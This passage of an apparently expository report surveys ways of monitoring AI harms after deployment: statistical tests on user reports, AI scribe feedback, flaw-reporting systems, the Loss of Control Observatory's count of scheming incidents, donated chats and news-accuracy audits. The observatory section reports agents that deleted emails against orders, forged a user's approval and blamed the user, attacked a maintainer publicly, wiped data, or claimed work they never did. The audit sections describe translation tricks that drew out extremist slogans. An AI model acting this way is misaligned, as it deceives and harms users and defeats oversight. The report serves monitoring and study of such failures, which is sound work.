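Here $h$ is the harm rate and $\rho$ is the number of reports per harmful event, with the subscript marking the group's values. $\rho$ resembles the reporting probability of a news database, except that it also counts false reports. If the group files at most $b$ times as many reports per harmful event as the average user, its harm rate must be at least $\beta/b$ times the average. For example, if over-75s file at most 1.2 times as many, their harm rate is at least 1.25 times the average, but if they file 1.5 times as many, the same alarm is consistent with no extra harm.

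A figure for the harm rate itself requires stronger assumptions. Let $t$ be the rate at which harmed members of the group report, and $f$ the rate at which unharmed members do, both as multiples of the average reporting rate across all users. Provided $t$ exceeds $f$,

$$h_G \geq \frac{\beta - f}{t - f}$$

With $\beta = 1.5$, $t = 2$ and $f = 1$, at least half the group has been harmed. But $t$ and $f$ can't be determined from the reports and have to be guessed, so the result is only as accurate as those guesses.

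The administrator must also know each group's share of users, which an outside body may have to get from the company. But a group's share of relevant conversations may be a better baseline than its share of users. Older people, for example, are more likely to take warfarin and to ask about it.

#### Results on vaccines and mortgages

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried the test on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They took the reports from the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and processed the reports in the order they had arrived. With $\beta = 2$, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, which had arrived by 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that these groups were at higher risk.

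The researchers had the advantage of already knowing to look for myocarditis. They also had to estimate the size of each group from separate vaccination figures for age and sex.

Their second trial combined real US mortgage decisions made by three large lenders in 2019 with simulated reports. The researchers counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They defined 115 groups by race, sex and age. They made financially healthy applicants the most likely to report a refusal in one simulation and the least likely in another.

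With $\beta = 1.2$, the betting version needed an average of 638 reports in the first simulation and 403 in the second. In both, the groups it flagged first had these refusals at about 1.7 times the average rate. With $\beta = 1.8$, the averages rose to about 16,400 and 4,600 reports. A faster test, whose guarantee holds only approximately, did worse when the wrong people complained. In one setting, the groups it flagged averaged only 1.05 times the normal rate of harm. A high refusal rate doesn't prove discrimination, since lenders consider more than debt and income.

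### What vaccine and aviation reports can detect

VAERS has existed for decades, and its strength is finding side effects that nobody thought to look for. Patients may report to it, and manufacturers and health professionals must report certain events. The two federal agencies that run it look for vaccines with an unusually high number of reports of the same problem, then investigate further. In early 2021, doctors had published scattered cases of myocarditis, but too few to show who was most at risk. Analysts combined VAERS reports and found that the cases were concentrated in young men.

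Aviation has a similar system, in which pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA. Such systems also collect near misses, as Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. If a pilot mishears an altitude and corrects the mistake in time, the crew may be the only people who know. A hundred such reports could show that two similar-sounding instructions are easy to confuse. AI users have near misses too, as when a patient checks a chatbot's advice with a pharmacist and finds it was wrong.

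Neither system can show how often these things happen. Health agencies know roughly how many vaccine doses people have received, but they don't know what share of illnesses after vaccination gets reported, and that share can change quickly. Once myocarditis is in the news, a young man with chest pain is more likely to see a doctor, and the doctor is more likely to file a report. Some reported illnesses would also have occurred without the vaccine. With AI products, outsiders usually don't know what share of problems gets reported or how much people use the product.

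Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad or vague reporting requirements can swamp a system with poor data. They would make reporting compulsory only for narrowly defined, severe events and keep it voluntary for everything else.

### Doctors' feedback on AI scribes

The best evidence on how such reports work for AI comes from hospitals. An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied the comments that doctors at a large US hospital system typed into Abridge's scribe between June 2024 and October 2025.

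The product had covered 50,123 appointments with 470 doctors. Only 467 appointments (0.93%) had a written comment, and these came from 55 doctors. Software grouped the comments by topic, and the researchers set aside 77 that were unrelated to safety. The other 390 fell into eight groups.

| Topic | Comments | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 72 (18.5%) | Misspelled drug name, wrong dose |
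| Sleep medicine | 67 (17.2%) | Missing symptoms of a sleep disorder |
| Wording and references to patients | 61 (15.6%) | Wrong name or pronoun |
| Record of discussions | 59 (15.1%) | Surgical options left out |
| Mistaken identity | 37 (9.5%) | Relative's words attributed to the patient |
| Formatting | 34 (8.7%) | Examination findings in the wrong section |
| Assessment and plan | 32 (8.2%) | Information missing or misplaced |
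| History and plan together | 28 (7.2%) | Diagnosis missing, or an issue nobody discussed |

The table shows that the errors occur, and it gives the hospital specific things to check, such as instructions for gradually reducing a dose. It should not be read as a ranking of risks, because a single doctor wrote 151 of the 467 comments, and the sleep medicine group seems to come from one specialist who commented often.

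The researchers also analysed 428 survey responses from 279 doctors, most of whom used other companies' scribes. Some said that the scribe had invented diagnoses and examination findings. Others said that it prevented mistakes they would have made while typing and listening at once, a benefit that an error-reporting form would not record.

The lack of comments from the other 415 doctors is little evidence that their notes were accurate, since a busy doctor may correct a note without telling anyone. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a systematic audit, gives some idea of what such feedback can miss. It examined 565 notes that three commercial scribes had produced from the same 142 consultations, some of them scripted. AI models searched for errors, and two other models tried to refute each important one. After this check, 618 errors remained, and 15.4% of the notes left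 something out. The two studies covered different products and settings, so their figures can't be combined to calculate how often doctors report errors, but it seems likely that most scribe errors never lead to a comment.

Counting comments can also hide the most serious one. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes 107 comments on another tool, Hyperscribe, over about three months. The project team linked each comment to a record of the investigation into it. Some led to a fix, such as new instructions to help the model distinguish past from current medication orders. Others needed only an explanation that the tool was working as designed. But the team was also investigating a mixing of data between patients that had no clear cause. A hospital should act on a single report of that kind without waiting for a statistical pattern.

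### A standard flaw report

People outside a hospital may not know where to send a report. The fault they found may also affect several companies, since a trick that defeats one chatbot's safeguards often works on others. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 authors that addresses both problems and calls for legal protection for researchers who act in good faith.

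"In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough" proposes a standard form that identifies the system and the time, describes the flaw, explains how to reproduce it and names any policy it violates. For bad outputs, it recommends stating how often they appear in response to relevant prompts. A report of seven bad answers in 200 attempts is far more useful to a developer than one screenshot.

Reports of flaws would go to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass them to every affected developer, host and app maker, and to government agencies where appropriate. The public would learn of the flaws after a delay that gave companies time to fix them.

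In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found forms with between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. After consulting 49 experts, they built an open-source reporting website with up to 30 fields, six of them required. The site prepares a single machine-readable report and suggests which organisations should receive it. Because possessing child sexual abuse material can be illegal even as evidence, the site asks about it at the start and directs people to the proper authorities.

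When the site opened on 1 July 2026, it was still a demonstration. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explained in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations were receiving reports through it. One recipient is the CERT Coordination Center, which has long handled software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT's experts will review these reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. That covers much of what the proposed centre was meant to do, at least for the flaws that CERT accepts.

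Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. The site keeps no central store of reports, which protects reporters and gives attackers less to steal, but leaves recipients to count the reports and look for patterns themselves. If recipients later pool their files, they will have to identify duplicates, since the same report may have gone to several of them.

### False, duplicate and organised reports

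Any reporting form open to anyone attracts bad reports, and AI has made them easy to write. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes machine-written reports overloading security teams and the bounty programmes that pay people for finding flaws.

Random false reports can hide a real pattern. Suppose the pharmacy receives one false report for every genuine one, and the false ones come from all ages in proportion to use. The over-75s' share of reports then falls from 30% to 20%. That is still above the 15% threshold, but even with the best choice of bet, the test would need roughly 500 reports instead of about 65.

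Conversely, an organised campaign can create a false pattern. In the same example, eight false reports in a row from people claiming to be over 75 would take the pot from 1 to 137 and set off the alarm. The guarantee against false alarms assumes that reports arrive independently, so it offers no protection against people who coordinate or one person who files many times.

Administrators can count people instead of reports, or repeat the analysis without the most active reporters. Neither method is fully reliable, because a person who reports ten times may have had ten bad experiences. Dai, Huang and colleagues tried a simple rule for handling unusually active doctors, and it did not help. A sudden burst of similar complaints is a warning sign of a campaign, but the GPT-4o complaints also came in a burst, so software that automatically deleted bursts would have discarded them.

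Asking for proof of use, such as a receipt or conversation log, makes fraud harder but deters people who want to stay anonymous. Paying only for reports that prove correct gives people a reason to be careful, but someone who can easily generate a thousand reports may still submit them in the hope that some are right.

A more dependable remedy is to investigate a random sample of the reports. If an administrator has 500 reports, checks 50 and confirms 30, about 300 of the 500 are probably genuine, with a margin of error of roughly 70. This works only if investigators can get the evidence, and it doesn't account for people who never reported.

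To find those people, a monitor has to start from a sample of the system's uses instead of from complaints. A hospital could have reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen notes written by its AI scribe and see which of the errors doctors had already reported. If the reviewers found 150 errors and doctors had reported three of them, the reporting probability would be about 2%. Three reports are too few for a precise figure, but the hospital would know that almost none of the errors were reaching its comment box.

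## Conversations that users publish or donate

Transcripts let outside monitors read what a user asked and what the AI system answered, instead of relying on somebody's account of it, as they must with the complaint forms and news stories described so far. Monitors get transcripts from users who post them online, users who donate their chat histories, and panels of people who let software record what they do.

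### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The observatory searches X (formerly Twitter) for signs of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers did not intend. It also counts "scheming-related" behaviour that need not involve deceit, such as openly ignoring an instruction. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the observatory's prototype handled posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

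| Step | Method | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Keyword search | 3,391,950 posts |
| Screening | A fast, cheap language model discards clearly irrelevant posts | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 gives each post 0 to 9 points, and 5 or more count | 895 posts |
| Removing duplicates | Software groups posts about the same event | 690 groups |
| Review | Inspection of groups with three or more posts | 698 incidents |

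The search matched posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting misbehaviour ("sabotage") or alarm ("yikes"), and included an image or a link to a shared chat. The abstract describes the 183,420 screened posts as transcripts, but some may only describe bad behaviour, because such posts could pass the screening and the screening model was instructed to keep anything doubtful.

The scoring instructions were stricter. They required the model to give 0 to a post without a transcript and to choose the lower score when unsure. To earn 5 points, a post needed a transcript or screenshot of behaviour that looked misaligned or covert, and a mundane explanation had to be less plausible, though the evidence could still be partial.

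Removing duplicates made a large difference. One story, about an agent that deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. The final review made mistakes. It counted five posts about Replit, a coding service, as five incidents, although the paper describes two as later reports of events already in the group and a third as a round-up. One of those events, the deletion of a company's database, appears to be one that *Fortune* covered in July 2025, before the study period began. These mistakes barely affect the total of 698, but nobody reviewed the smaller groups. The paper also lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software for "manual review", so the model that scored the posts seems to have helped check the groups.

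Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5 and only one scored 8. In that case, an agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. In a more typical case, Claude wrote itself a message approving the launch of a website, launched the site, and then claimed the user had written the message. Most of the harm was minor or reversible, though one coding agent wiped out a system holding two and a half years of student submissions.

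Transcripts like these are good evidence of what an agent did but much weaker evidence of why. Several of the published examples rely on the agent's own confession. In one, an agent challenged by its user admitted that it had recommended a design because of a "control bias". Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so an admission made after an accusation is weak evidence of the agent's reasons. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its behaviour, and that misunderstood instructions could explain the most damaging cases.

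Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues had already argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on scheming was not rigorous enough to support strong claims either way. They compared it with earlier attempts to teach apes language, which failed partly because researchers never settled what would count as evidence. The observatory has a written standard, but it uses a language model to judge motives from a screenshot.

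### Why the count rose fivefold

The observatory found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, the number of screened posts rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and the number of posts combining AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. The upward trend remained after Shaffer Shane and colleagues adjusted for the volume of both kinds of post, so more talk about AI can't explain the whole increase.

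However, the comparison doesn't rule out growth in use as an explanation. More than 99% of the screened posts scored below 5, so the 1.7-fold figure mostly reflects jokes, rumours and weak complaints. Meanwhile, people were adopting agents that can run commands and delete files, and wider use could raise the count even if the agents misbehaved no more often.

The timing makes this plausible, since several coding agents and OpenClaw, free software for running a personal agent, came out during the period. A video critique, as summarized by the website Summify, attributes the rise mainly to OpenClaw's public launch on 25 January 2026, although Shaffer Shane and colleagues date the software's release to November 2025.

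The people posting may have changed too. Developers who run agents know how to capture a log, and posts with good evidence score higher, so better screenshots alone would raise the count. Users can also learn from a famous case what to look for. The software removes repeats of the deleted-email story but keeps any separate incidents that other people posted because of it.

Classifier error is harder to assess. The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts chosen to include both clear examples and irrelevant material. On weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, two human reviewers agreed at 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77. But Opus was the best of nine models on those same 52 posts, so its score is probably too high. The test also doesn't show how often the model wrongly passes a post in the real stream, where genuine cases are rare.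 If it wrongly passed only 0.2% of the screened posts, about 370 of the 895 would be mistakes.

If the error rate were constant, false incidents would grow only as fast as the screened posts, too slowly to explain a fivefold rise. But the rate may have risen, because as more posts concerned agents, the model would have screened more cases in which an agent misunderstood an order and appeared to defy it.

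Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede most of this. They list wider use of agents, more capable models and changes in reporting as possible causes, and say that measuring a model's tendency to scheme would require exposure data, which their method can't provide. They defend the data as a source of hypotheses and early warnings, and compare it with the UK's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected drug reactions that nobody can fully verify individually. This is a fair defence of collecting the cases, but the 4.9-fold rise doesn't show how AI systems' behaviour has changed, and growth in the use of agents probably explains much of it.

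Later figures also make the trend look less steep. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the June figure, and over 1,600 in the year so far. But the prototype had already found 319 in the 32 days to 12 March. If the method stayed the same, the count must have fallen in spring and then recovered. Shaffer Shane and colleagues estimated growth of 47% a month for the first five months, a rate that would have produced nearly 2,000 incidents in July.

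Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the 2026 cases. One exception involved an Australian gym member whose agent removed someone else from the waiting list for a morning class to get its user a place. News-based databases would miss most events this small. According to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents of every kind between May and July. The OECD's automated monitor picked up the observatory's July total, but entered all 300-odd cases as a single incident.

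### What a shared link proves

Many chatbots let a user create a public link to a conversation. Shaffer Shane and colleagues state that these links "cannot be doctored or faked". This is largely right about the words, because the link opens a page on the AI company's own site, where the user can't rewrite the chatbot's answer. Anyone checking a conversation has to open the link itself and not rely on a screenshot.

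A link to a genuine conversation can mislead because the shared page may omit information that shaped the chatbot's answer. For example, a user could write in the chatbot's personal settings that it should always call ibuprofen safe, then ask whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. The shared page could show the question and the dangerous answer without the setting that caused it. It may also leave out the operator's instructions, uploaded files, and anything the chatbot saved from earlier conversations.

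Users can also ask for a new answer as often as they like and share the worst one. If a chatbot gives a bad answer 5% of the time, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one. The shared link would then show that the chatbot can fail, but not how often. Links can also disappear, so a monitor should save a dated copy.

Screenshots are easier to forge and crop than chat links, but they can capture things that links don't cover, such as a coding agent working in a command-line window. A monitor who accepted only links would miss many of the observatory's most serious cases. Neither format proves what happened outside the conversation. Agents sometimes report work they never did, so a monitor should check the server's logs when an agent says it has deleted a database.

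### When sharing exposes people

Some users publish more than they realise. In mid-2025, ChatGPT's sharing menu let users make a chat discoverable by search engines. *Fast Company* found thousands of these chats in Google's results, some about intimate problems, and OpenAI withdrew the option. Weeks later, *Forbes* reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok, and that users had not been warned that sharing a chat would make it searchable.

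The observatory assumes that people who post about misbehaving AI want others to examine the evidence. It strips usernames before analysis and uses language models only where the posts won't be kept for training. But its published examples link to the original posts, which readers need to check the evidence, and those links also lead to the person who posted it. A screenshot may also show a client's name or a colleague's message, and those people haven't consented.

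### Donated chat histories

In data donation, users give researchers their own records. Researchers may recruit participants through advertisements, patient groups or survey companies. A participant typically asks the chatbot company for a copy of their history and uploads the file they receive. Some research tools first open the file on the participant's computer, extract only the parts that the study needs, and let the participant delete items before sending anything. A donated history can cover months and include dull conversations that users would be unlikely to post. However, it usually lacks the operator's instructions, and the user may have deleted chats before the study.

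*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from chat histories donated by 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many of them came from a support group. The researchers labelled the messages with 28 codes. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were both much more common in long conversations.

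A screenshot can't show a pattern that develops over thousands of messages. But the study included only people who reported harm, so it can't show how many users have such conversations or whether the chatbots caused the delusions. A chatbot's claims of sentience might keep people talking, or people who talk for longer might elicit more of these claims.

Other researchers collect conversations by offering a service. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to OpenAI's models through a public website if they agreed to have their chats collected. They released a million conversations as an open dataset, with times, approximate locations and hashed IP addresses. Over a tenth of the users' messages set off at least one of two automated toxicity filters. That figure can't be applied to ChatGPT's ordinary users, because the site mostly attracted technical people and,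 by requiring no account, may have appealed to people with something to hide. The site also used its own interface, so the conversations come from a different deployed system than the ChatGPT app.

Conversations that users agree to share can still contain sensitive information. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), a study of WildChat conversations, found personal identifiers in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code, presumably because people had pasted in letters and files without thinking about the details inside. Software can delete names and phone numbers, but the researchers also found descriptions of drug use and sexual preferences that no search for names would catch. Heavier redaction can also delete information that monitors need. If a monitor removed every drug and diagnosis from the pharmacy chatbot's conversations, nobody could tell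 which answers were dangerous.

### Browser panels

A browser panel records what people do online from the day they join. Participants agree to install tracking software, usually for money. Depending on the design, the software may store only the addresses of the pages they visit or the full text on the screen. Researchers need the full text to see what a chatbot told someone, because an address shows only that the person opened it. Capturing full text is far more intrusive, so careful researchers limit it to named sites and let participants pause it.

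The Pew Research Center used such a panel in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025) to analyse the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of visits.

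Unlike the observatory, the panel also counted the occasions on which nothing remarkable happened. But it didn't establish that summaries caused the drop in clicks, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of question than for others, and people may not need to click a result for a simple factual question even without a summary.

### Who is missing from each record

A transcript is published only if someone notices a failure, finds it striking and is free to post it, which excludes much confidential work. Companies also choose which incidents to publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Twenty-one come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This difference reflects how much each company publishes more than whose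 agents behave worse, and METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld far more severe cases.

Donated conversations are skewed more by who donates than by which events they share. A call for victims will over-represent victims, and a general call will over-represent people who are comfortable with strangers reading their chats. Someone who asks a chatbot about an affair or an illegal drug may never volunteer, or may delete those conversations first.

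Paid panels have the best chance of representing ordinary use, if recruitment doesn't depend on people's experience with AI. Researchers can invite people at randomly chosen addresses and then give more weight to underrepresented groups. They can't fully correct for privacy-conscious people refusing to be tracked, and participants may behave differently because they know about the tracking software.

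Panels are also small. If 900 people each have 30 chatbot conversations a month, a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has about a 24% chance of appearing that month. A search of millions of public posts is much more likely to find it. A browser extension cannot record an agent that runs in a command-line window, so even a large panel could miss the developers who post most of the observatory's cases.

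## Coordinated tests of AI assistants by outside organisations

Outside organisations can put the same question to several AI assistants by using the products themselves. Shared and donated conversations don't allow this, because they contain only what users happened to ask. In February 2025 the BBC published a test in which journalists found significant problems in over half of the answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then joined the BBC for a much larger test. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) reports the results from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, which each tested the assistants and together covered 14 languages.

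### How the broadcasters ran the test

The organisers started from a long list of questions that audiences had typed into search engines. They chose the 30 questions covered by the most participating broadcasters, without considering difficulty. The list included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Some broadcasters added questions about local news, which the headline figures leave out.

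Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the broadcasters put these questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, starting a new chat each time. They began each prompt with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible" to see how the assistants handled their journalism. Many broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites but lifted those blocks for the test. Finland's Yle ran the test in both Finnish and Swedish, so there were 23 sets of answers and 2,760 possible answers. Refusals, technical failures and staff absences reduced the total to 2,709, and adding the answers to local questions brought it to 3,062.

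A total of 271 journalists rated the answers without being told which assistant had written them. They judged five things:

- whether the facts and quotations were accurate
- whether the cited sources supported the claims
- whether the answer separated opinion from fact
- whether it added opinions that readers might attribute to the broadcaster
- whether it gave enough context for a non-expert

For each, the journalists could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it. They had guidance, in writing and on video, with examples of how to choose between ratings.

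Each broadcaster's project team then checked that every significant issue had clear evidence and the right label, and the central team checked again. These checks would catch journalists who were too harsh, but were less likely to catch errors that journalists had missed. As far as the published method shows, only one journalist rated each answer, so nobody knows how often two would have agreed.

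### What the journalists found

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and at least a minor issue in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, including those that gave no links. Significant inaccuracies appeared in 20% of answers, and 14% lacked important context. The table shows the share of each assistant's answers with significant issues, and its figures for facts exclude misquotations.

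| Assistant | Any issue | Sourcing | Facts | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini ranked last because of its sourcing, but it had the fewest significant factual errors. It did worse on quotations, and when these are included, all four assistants had accuracy error rates between 18% and 22%. A publisher who wants proper credit would therefore rank the assistants differently from a reader who mainly wants correct facts.

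The 45% is also an average that weights the four assistants equally, although people use some more than others. Without Gemini, the average would be about 34%. If ChatGPT received 80% of questions and the others shared the rest, it would be about 38%.

Some errors were basic. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told a broadcaster that Francis was the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a Radio France comedy segment and presented its jokes as reporting. Other errors were much harder to spot, and journalists said checking a single answer could take hours.

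### How precise is the 45%?

If a test collects 3,000 independent answers and 45% have a significant issue, the usual margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{3000}} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because these answers are not independent.

The results for the 23 sets, each containing about 118 answers, ranged from 26% to 67%. That 41-point range is wider than the 18 points or so that chance alone would probably have produced. Some journalists may have been stricter than others, and the assistants may have been worse in some languages. The EBU warns that the study was not designed to separate these causes, so it can't show that the assistants serve one country worse than another.

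The choice of questions also matters, because an unusually hard question raises the error rate in every set. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

A rough calculation from these two ranges gives a margin of error of about 4.5 points from differences between broadcasters and 3.5 points from differences between questions. The combined margin is nearly 6 points, so the 2,709 answers are about as informative as 300 independent ones. Even this estimate assumes that the broadcasters and questions were chosen at random from larger pools, which they were not.

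A margin of error does not account for a bias that all the raters share. In 36% of answers, the worst problem was minor. If slightly stricter journalists had rated a quarter of those problems as significant, the headline figure would have risen nine percentage points to 54%. More lenient journalists could have lowered it by as much. The finding that serious problems were common is much more reliable than the exact figure, since even the most favourable set had them in about a quarter of answers.

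### Did the assistants improve?

The BBC took part in both rounds, so its results can be compared. Significant issues appeared in 51% of the 362 answers collected in December 2024 and in 37% of the 237 collected about six months later. The simple margin of error on that 14-point fall is 8 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The share of answers with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, which is within the margin of error.

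But the test also changed between rounds. The organisers had to settle the second round's questions further in advance, so that round probably included fewer fast-moving stories. Assistants handle such stories badly, so having fewer would make them look better. However, the first round used business or paid versions of three of the assistants, and the second used free ones, which would probably make those assistants look worse. The comparison suggests improvement but can't show how much of it came from the assistants.

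When the results came out, EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) said that the broadcasters were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No later round seems to have appeared. In July 2026, when the EBU called for AI companies to be accountable for the accuracy of news, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the 2025 figures.

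### Objections to the study

The broadcasters have an interest in the result. AI assistants compete with them for readers, and the EBU was already pressing regulators to act when it announced the findings. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster's announcement of the same study, calls for regulation and for creators to get "a fair share in the returns" from their content. Hiding the assistants' names protected against favouring one company over another, but not against harshness towards all four. Requiring evidence is a better safeguard, since anyone can check a fact such as who was pope in May 2025. It works less well for context, where journalists had to decide how much a reader needs to know. People with no stake in the outcome could rate a sample of the same answers again to test for bias.

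The questions came from real searches, but the organisers picked topics that broadcasters had covered, so they are also not a random sample of what people ask. The test asked assistants to rely on a particular broadcaster, which few users do, and that request may have caused some of the errors. In 15% of answers, mostly Gemini's, the assistant named the broadcaster as its source without giving a link, and it might have done so less often without the request. Lifting the website blocks had the opposite effect, because it gave the assistants better material than they normally have. A second run without the request, and with the blocks in place, would have shown how much each mattered.

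The EBU tested free versions, which may do worse than paid ones, because most people probably use them and because accurate news shouldn't depend on a subscription. This choice suits a study of ordinary use, but readers can infer little from the results about paid versions. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, couldn't tell which version of a chatbot people were using in apps, so it tested models through their APIs. An API test makes it easier to choose a model but misses the app's own instructions, filters and search tools.

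The most serious objection to the EBU study today is its age. ChatGPT's default model had already changed by the time the study came out in October 2025, and several generations have followed. In February 2026, researchers asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day news, in six regions and languages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports that many of the chatbots scored over 90% on multiple-choice questions, but that scores fell when they had to answer in their own words. These scores can't be compared with the EBU's, because a multiple-choice test doesn't assess sourcing or context. But the EBU's 45% figure now describes products that people no longer use, and only a new round of the study could replace it.

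### Three audits from 2026

Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, argues that audits by three groups reached much the same result, with chatbots usually resisting an openly hostile question but giving way to a sympathetic or patient one. The original studies differ a good deal in their questions and scoring methods.

| Audit | Prompts | Scoring | Main result |
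|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | 180 conversations of 10 prompts, with staff playing users | Two analysts, risk from 1 to 5 | About 1 in 30 answers from mainstream systems was high-risk |
| Factiverse and Revontulet | 208 prompts about one terrorist attack | Two AI models, pass or fail | 64% to 96% accuracy |
| NewsGuard | Neutral, leading and malicious questions about current false claims | Repeats the claim, debunks it or declines to answer | Repeated false claims over 28% of the time |

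#### Conversations about extremism

In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) tested ten systems for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism. Seven were general chatbots and three were companion apps. The conversations covered antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. The user was curious about these views, already convinced of them or looking to act on them.

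Two analysts held separate conversations with each system, starting from the same two prompts. Each scored both conversations before seeing the other's scores, and they then discussed their disagreements. After discussion, they still disagreed on fewer than 100 of the 1,800 answers, and they averaged their scores for those. This is more careful than the broadcasters' use of a single rater, although discussion makes people more likely to agree.

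Arya, a chatbot from Gab, a platform friendly to the far right, gave high-risk answers to 162 of its 180 prompts. The other nine assistants gave high-risk answers about once in 30 times, and their average risk score rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end.

Dukić and colleagues suggest that safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on. But the analysts could choose their own prompts after the first two and were told to press harder when they saw a harmful or inconsistent answer, so some of the rise may come from harder questions. This freedom also meant that the systems did not all face the same test, though that could hardly explain a gap as large as the one between Arya and the rest.

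#### Conspiracy theories about a terrorist attack

*Norway's deadliest terrorist attack, through the eyes of AI chatbots* (Vatndal, Setty and Jacob, 2026), by staff of the Norwegian company Factiverse, describes a test of nine chatbots on the attacks of 22 July 2011, in which a far-right extremist killed 77 people. Analysts at Revontulet, a firm that tracks extremism, wrote 104 prompts and used them in both English and Norwegian. The test produced 5,616 answers, which works out at three from each chatbot per prompt in each language.

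The chatbots mostly got the facts right and refused blunt requests, such as one for a tribute to the attacker. They did worse when an ordinary question contained a false assumption. Some rejected a conspiracy theory but acknowledged the "legitimate concerns" behind it in the same answer. Several refused to write an extremist slogan but produced it when asked for a translation.

Two AI models, xAI's Grok and one from OpenAI, graded each answer against a criterion written for that prompt. Their results differed by as much as 17 points, more than half of the 32-point gap between the best and worst chatbots. Each model also graded a chatbot from its own company. Grok was the more lenient grader, but Grok and OpenAI's chatbot still finished among the worst three.

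Revontulet's staff checked by hand the prompts with the highest failure rates. Like the broadcasters' checks, this is better at finding answers that the graders wrongly failed than those they wrongly passed. Having people mark a random sample of passes and failures would have shown which grader to trust. Vatndal and colleagues have not released the full dataset because the material is sensitive, so outsiders can't easily do this.

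Factiverse also has a commercial interest. Its claim-detection software helped select statements for human review in the audit. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK and the Swedish broadcaster SVT use the company's products, according to EU DisinfoLab, which researches disinformation.

#### False claims in the news

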